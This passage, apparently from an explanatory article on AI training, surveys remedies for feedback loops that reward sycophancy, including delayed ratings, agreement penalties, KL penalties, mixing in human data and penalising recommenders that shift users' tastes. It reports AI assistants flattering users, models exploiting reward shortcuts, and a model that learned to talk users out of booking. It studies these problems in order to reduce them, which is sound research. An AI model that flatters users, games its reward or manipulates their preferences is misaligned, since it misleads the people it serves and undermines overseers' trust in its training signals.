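| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that counts immediate ratings would miss the problem, because the two assistants scored almost the same until people found out what they had bought (first row).

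This is good evidence that later ratings can correct a fixed proxy error. They might also weaken a feedback loop that runs through users' tastes, because a user's taste for flattery doesn't affect whether a television has the right resolution. But participants in the experiment learned of a clear outcome immediately, while someone who follows an assistant's advice in a family quarrel may never learn whether it was good.

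Simulating outcomes avoids waiting for real ones but introduces the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to mislead the simulator, which can predict outcomes without seeing the conversation. But a simulator that wrongly predicts that a product will work would still reward the assistant for recommending it.

### Fixing or combining rewards

If a developer trains the reward model in advance and never updates it, the assistant's behaviour cannot change how the model scores replies. Amodei and colleagues suggested this defence in 2016. It removes the feedback loop through the reward but keeps all of the reward model's original errors. A fixed reward model also becomes outdated, as the fixed labels did in majority-vote training. For example, one trained on last year's replies may misjudge a new kind of reply.

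One compromise is to combine user ratings with another signal. Suppose thumbs ratings make up half of the reward, and the other half is a check that users' tastes can't affect, such as whether a program runs correctly. If users come to like flattery more, the reward for flattery rises only half as much as it would with ratings alone, so the loop gain also halves. The second signal may also correct some of the ratings' original bias.

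The combined signals need to have different faults. Thumbs ratings, time spent in the app and a reward model trained on thumbs ratings could all favour flattery, and adding them together would provide little protection. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update suggests that the weight given to each signal also matters.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer who knows which way the reward is biased can subtract the bias. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. The corrected reward is

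r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

where A is again 1 for agreement and 0 for a correction. With m₁ and m₀ again standing for the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and correcting replies, the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the example where the base model agrees 40% of the time, every agreeing reply earns 1.0 and every correction 0.5. So m₁ is exp(β), m₀ is exp(0.5β), and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.5β. Dividing by β gives λ = 0.5. Both kinds of reply then earn 0.5, training has no reason to favour either, and agreement stays at 40% however strong the optimisation.

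The penalty needed can depend on the strength of training, β. In the other invented example, where 5% of corrections earn 2.4 and the rest earn 0.4, the penalty is 0.32 when β is 1 and zero when β is 4, because strong training already reduces agreement. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single one that works on average. Either kind of penalty only restores the base model's rate of agreement, so the original 40% remains.

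It also requires a program that can recognise when a user's belief is false and when a reply endorses it. Suppose the program misses one agreeing reply in five, perhaps because the reply endorses the belief by leaving out the evidence against it. With a penalty of 0.5 and β = 4, agreement rises to 60%. That is better than the 83% without a penalty, but about two thirds of the agreeing replies are now ones the program misses, so training has partly replaced obvious flattery with subtle flattery.

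Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The closest case in a deployed product is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained against a sycophancy score. By OpenAI's own scoring, it flattered users much less than GPT-4o did.

### Limiting each update

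Doubling the KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves from a reference model, halves β and therefore the rise in the log odds of agreement. With a gap of 0.5, one round takes agreement from 40% to 46% instead of 52%. Agreement still rises because the penalty contains no information about which replies are better, so it slows a move towards honesty as much as a move towards flattery.

How well the penalty damps a loop depends on the reference model. If the company always uses the original model, the pull back towards it never weakens. Halving β then halves the invented assistant's loop gain, from about 0.24 to 0.12.

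If the company uses the latest model as the reference in each round, any deviation carries over in full and users' reaction adds to it, so the gain is about 1 + 0.24, or 1.24. Halving β lowers the gain to 1.12, but no amount of extra caution brings it below 1. Many small steps, each starting where the last one ended, can move the model as far as a few large steps.

Updating the model less often has a similar limit. The loop runs fewer times each year, and there is more time to spot a problem. But users also have longer to get used to each version, so their tastes may change more between updates. Sculley and colleagues also warned that slow loops are the hardest to notice.

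### Keeping human data

When models learn from text or labels that earlier models produced, a natural remedy is to keep some human data in the mix. The clearest mathematical case comes from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They study a chain of simple linear models, each trained on data that includes the previous model's output. If each generation's data replaces the old data, the error of the nth model is E × n. If the data accumulates, it is

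E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64E. The first model's error, E, depends on how noisy the data is and how many examples each generation adds. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so the squared error it contributes shrinks by a factor of n². After 100 generations, the error is 100E with replacement and 1.635E with accumulation.

The researchers saw the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. Error rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, only more slowly, so the larger dataset explained only part of the difference. Accumulating data worked less well for pictures of faces, where error rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such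 as glasses.

The later paper *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves for similar linear models that even 1% of generated data can cause collapse, meaning that more data eventually stops helping. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that error grows without limit. The two results can both be true, because error can stay bounded without ever reaching zero. In the simplest case in *Strong Model Collapse*, error can't fall below about p² × D, where p is the generated share of the data and D measures how far the generated data differs from real data. That floor is a ten-thousandth of D when p is 1% and a quarter of D when p is 50%.

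Later work has mostly narrowed down the conditions for damping the feedback. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that accumulating data almost surely prevents runaway error in linear regression, not just on average. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a ratio of human to generated data above which repeated training stays stable. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that mixing human and generated data leaves an error floor, but shows that training in two stages can avoid it.

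The kind of generated text also matters. In large-scale tests with a single round of training, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that adding rephrased human text didn't necessarily hurt, while adding newly written textbook-style material often did. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation still produces a worse final model than real data alone.

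Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, connect human data directly to loop gain. Suppose a website gains m labels from people and k labels from the latest model in each round, and each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most δ. The long-run bias is then at most

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

The model's share of new labels, k ÷ (m + k), acts as the loop gain because only those labels pass the bias on. The limit is 5δ if that share is 80% and 2δ if it is 50%. The gain is below 1 as long as people contribute any labels.

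Even with a gain below 1, the bias can become large if the initial error, δ, is large. In one experiment, 70% of the people in certain kinds of photo, such as pictures of cooking, were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when humans supplied a fifth of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. In another experiment with a small initial error, the bias rose by less than one percentage point.

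The researchers also reduced δ by changing how a model chooses its answers. If two thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, a model that always gives its best guess will label everyone a nurse. A model that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time will make more mistakes on individual photos but preserve the original proportion.

All these results assume that people supply the same kind of data as before, which isn't true when the assistant changes its users' tastes. If months of flattery have changed how people rate replies, fresh human ratings will pass that change on to the next model instead of diluting it. Ratings from before the change, or from people who haven't used the assistant, would be more useful.

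Filtering the generated data can cause new problems. When Williams and colleagues tried it, their model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking.

### A second view of the answer

A model that rewards its own answers has no human data to fall back on, but it can use a second source of labels. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this, both with majority votes. In the first, the model answers a maths problem and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. In the second, the labels come from a *teacher*, a slowly changing copy of the model. After each step, the teacher becomes a weighted average of itself and the model in training. If the teacher's own weight were 99%, for example, it would take about 69 steps to absorb half of a sudden change in the model.

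The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base solved on four maths tests after training.

| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased question | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

Both versions beat ordinary voting on the first three tests and did slightly worse on AIME24, the hardest. Zhang and colleagues also report that training remained stable where other self-rewards collapsed.

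Neither version removes the reward for the shortcut, however. A model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every rephrased question, so it gets the full reward. A slow teacher would eventually learn to answer 0 as well. But both versions make the shortcut harder to reach, because a habit is rewarded only if it appears in both phrasings of the question or lasts long enough for the teacher to learn it. For a model that grades essays, a judge that hasn't seen the earlier dialogue plays a similar role.

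### Penalising changes in users

The most direct way to weaken a feedback loop that works by changing users' preferences is to penalize the system for changing them. Carroll and colleagues first train a model on past clicks to predict how each user's preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then reward the recommender for showing items that suit both the user's current preferences and the preferences the user would have had without the recommender.

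This requires deciding what "without it" means. The researchers give two baselines the same weight as current preferences: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if a recommender picked items at random. In the next table, higher scores mean that the items suited those preferences better. Both systems use reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
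|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored very well when judged by the tastes it had created, but worse than nothing by the other two standards. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by 30%. The gains in the last two rows are unsurprising because training targeted them directly, but they show that a recommender can satisfy all three standards at once, at least with simulated users.

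The predictions were less reliable when the researchers used the learned model of users for everything. The model predicted a combined score of 7.17 for an unpenalised recommender trained this way, but the true score was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised system higher.

Neither baseline is neutral. Judging recommendations by people's initial preferences penalises a recommender for introducing someone to jazz, and if that person has used the site for years, its recommendations have already shaped those preferences. Random recommendations reflect the catalogue, so on a site with mostly celebrity gossip, a growing taste for gossip would count as natural. In the simulation, random recommendations also changed people's preferences, but in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

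Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal baseline would be how someone's tastes would develop if they knew everything on offer and chose freely. Nobody can observe that, so a company that uses such a penalty has to decide which changes in its users are acceptable, a decision it could previously avoid by counting clicks.

### Lowering the gain or correcting the error

The next table compares the remedies by their effect on the two kinds of fault.

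| Remedy | Lowers loop gain? | Corrects a fixed proxy error? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the chance of being shown | Yes, for loops through exposure | No |
| Ratings after the outcome | Possibly | Yes, if the outcome is clear |
| Fixed reward | Yes | No |
| Several independent signals | Yes | Partly |
| Constant agreement penalty | No | Yes, with a reliable detector |
| KL penalty from the original model | Yes | No, but it limits the damage |
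| Smaller steps from the latest model | Slightly | No |
| Human data alongside generated data | Yes, unless the people have changed | No |
| Rephrased questions or a slow teacher | Probably | No |
| Penalty for changing preferences | Yes | Partly |

The example of the invented assistant with the moving reward shows why it helps to address both. Suppose the company estimates the agreement penalty at 0.4 when it should be 0.5.

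| Remedy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| Steps half as large | 46% | 53% | 61% | 69% |
| Fixed reward | 52% | 64% | 75% | 83% |
| KL penalty from the original model | 52% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| Agreement penalty of 0.4 | 42% | 45% | 49% | 54% |
| Agreement penalty and KL penalty together | 42% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

With the agreement penalty alone, agreement is still accelerating in the fourth round, because the loop magnifies the small error in the estimate. With the KL penalty alone, agreement levels off, but 16 points too high. Using both penalties keeps agreement within about three points of where it started.

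Even the exact agreement penalty of 0.5 wouldn't be safe unless something also lowered the gain. If chance pushed agreement from 40% to 45%, it would reach 52% four rounds later. With a KL penalty on divergence from the original model, it would fall back to 41% in the next round. The alternative is to measure how much users reward flattery in every round and re-estimate the agreement penalty accordingly.

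Launch reviews and early stopping can prevent the worst results without changing either fault, so the same pressure returns when training resumes.

Tests on deployed systems, such as GPT-5 and the search engine of Joachims and colleagues, have mostly measured whether a remedy improved the product. The 2026 field experiment in which fresh data improved later recommendations comes closer to showing a weaker loop, but none of these tests measured the loop gain before and after the remedy. To do that, a company would have to retrain two versions of a system for several rounds, one with the remedy and one without, each on its own group of users. It could then compare how fast a small difference in behaviour grew or faded in each version.
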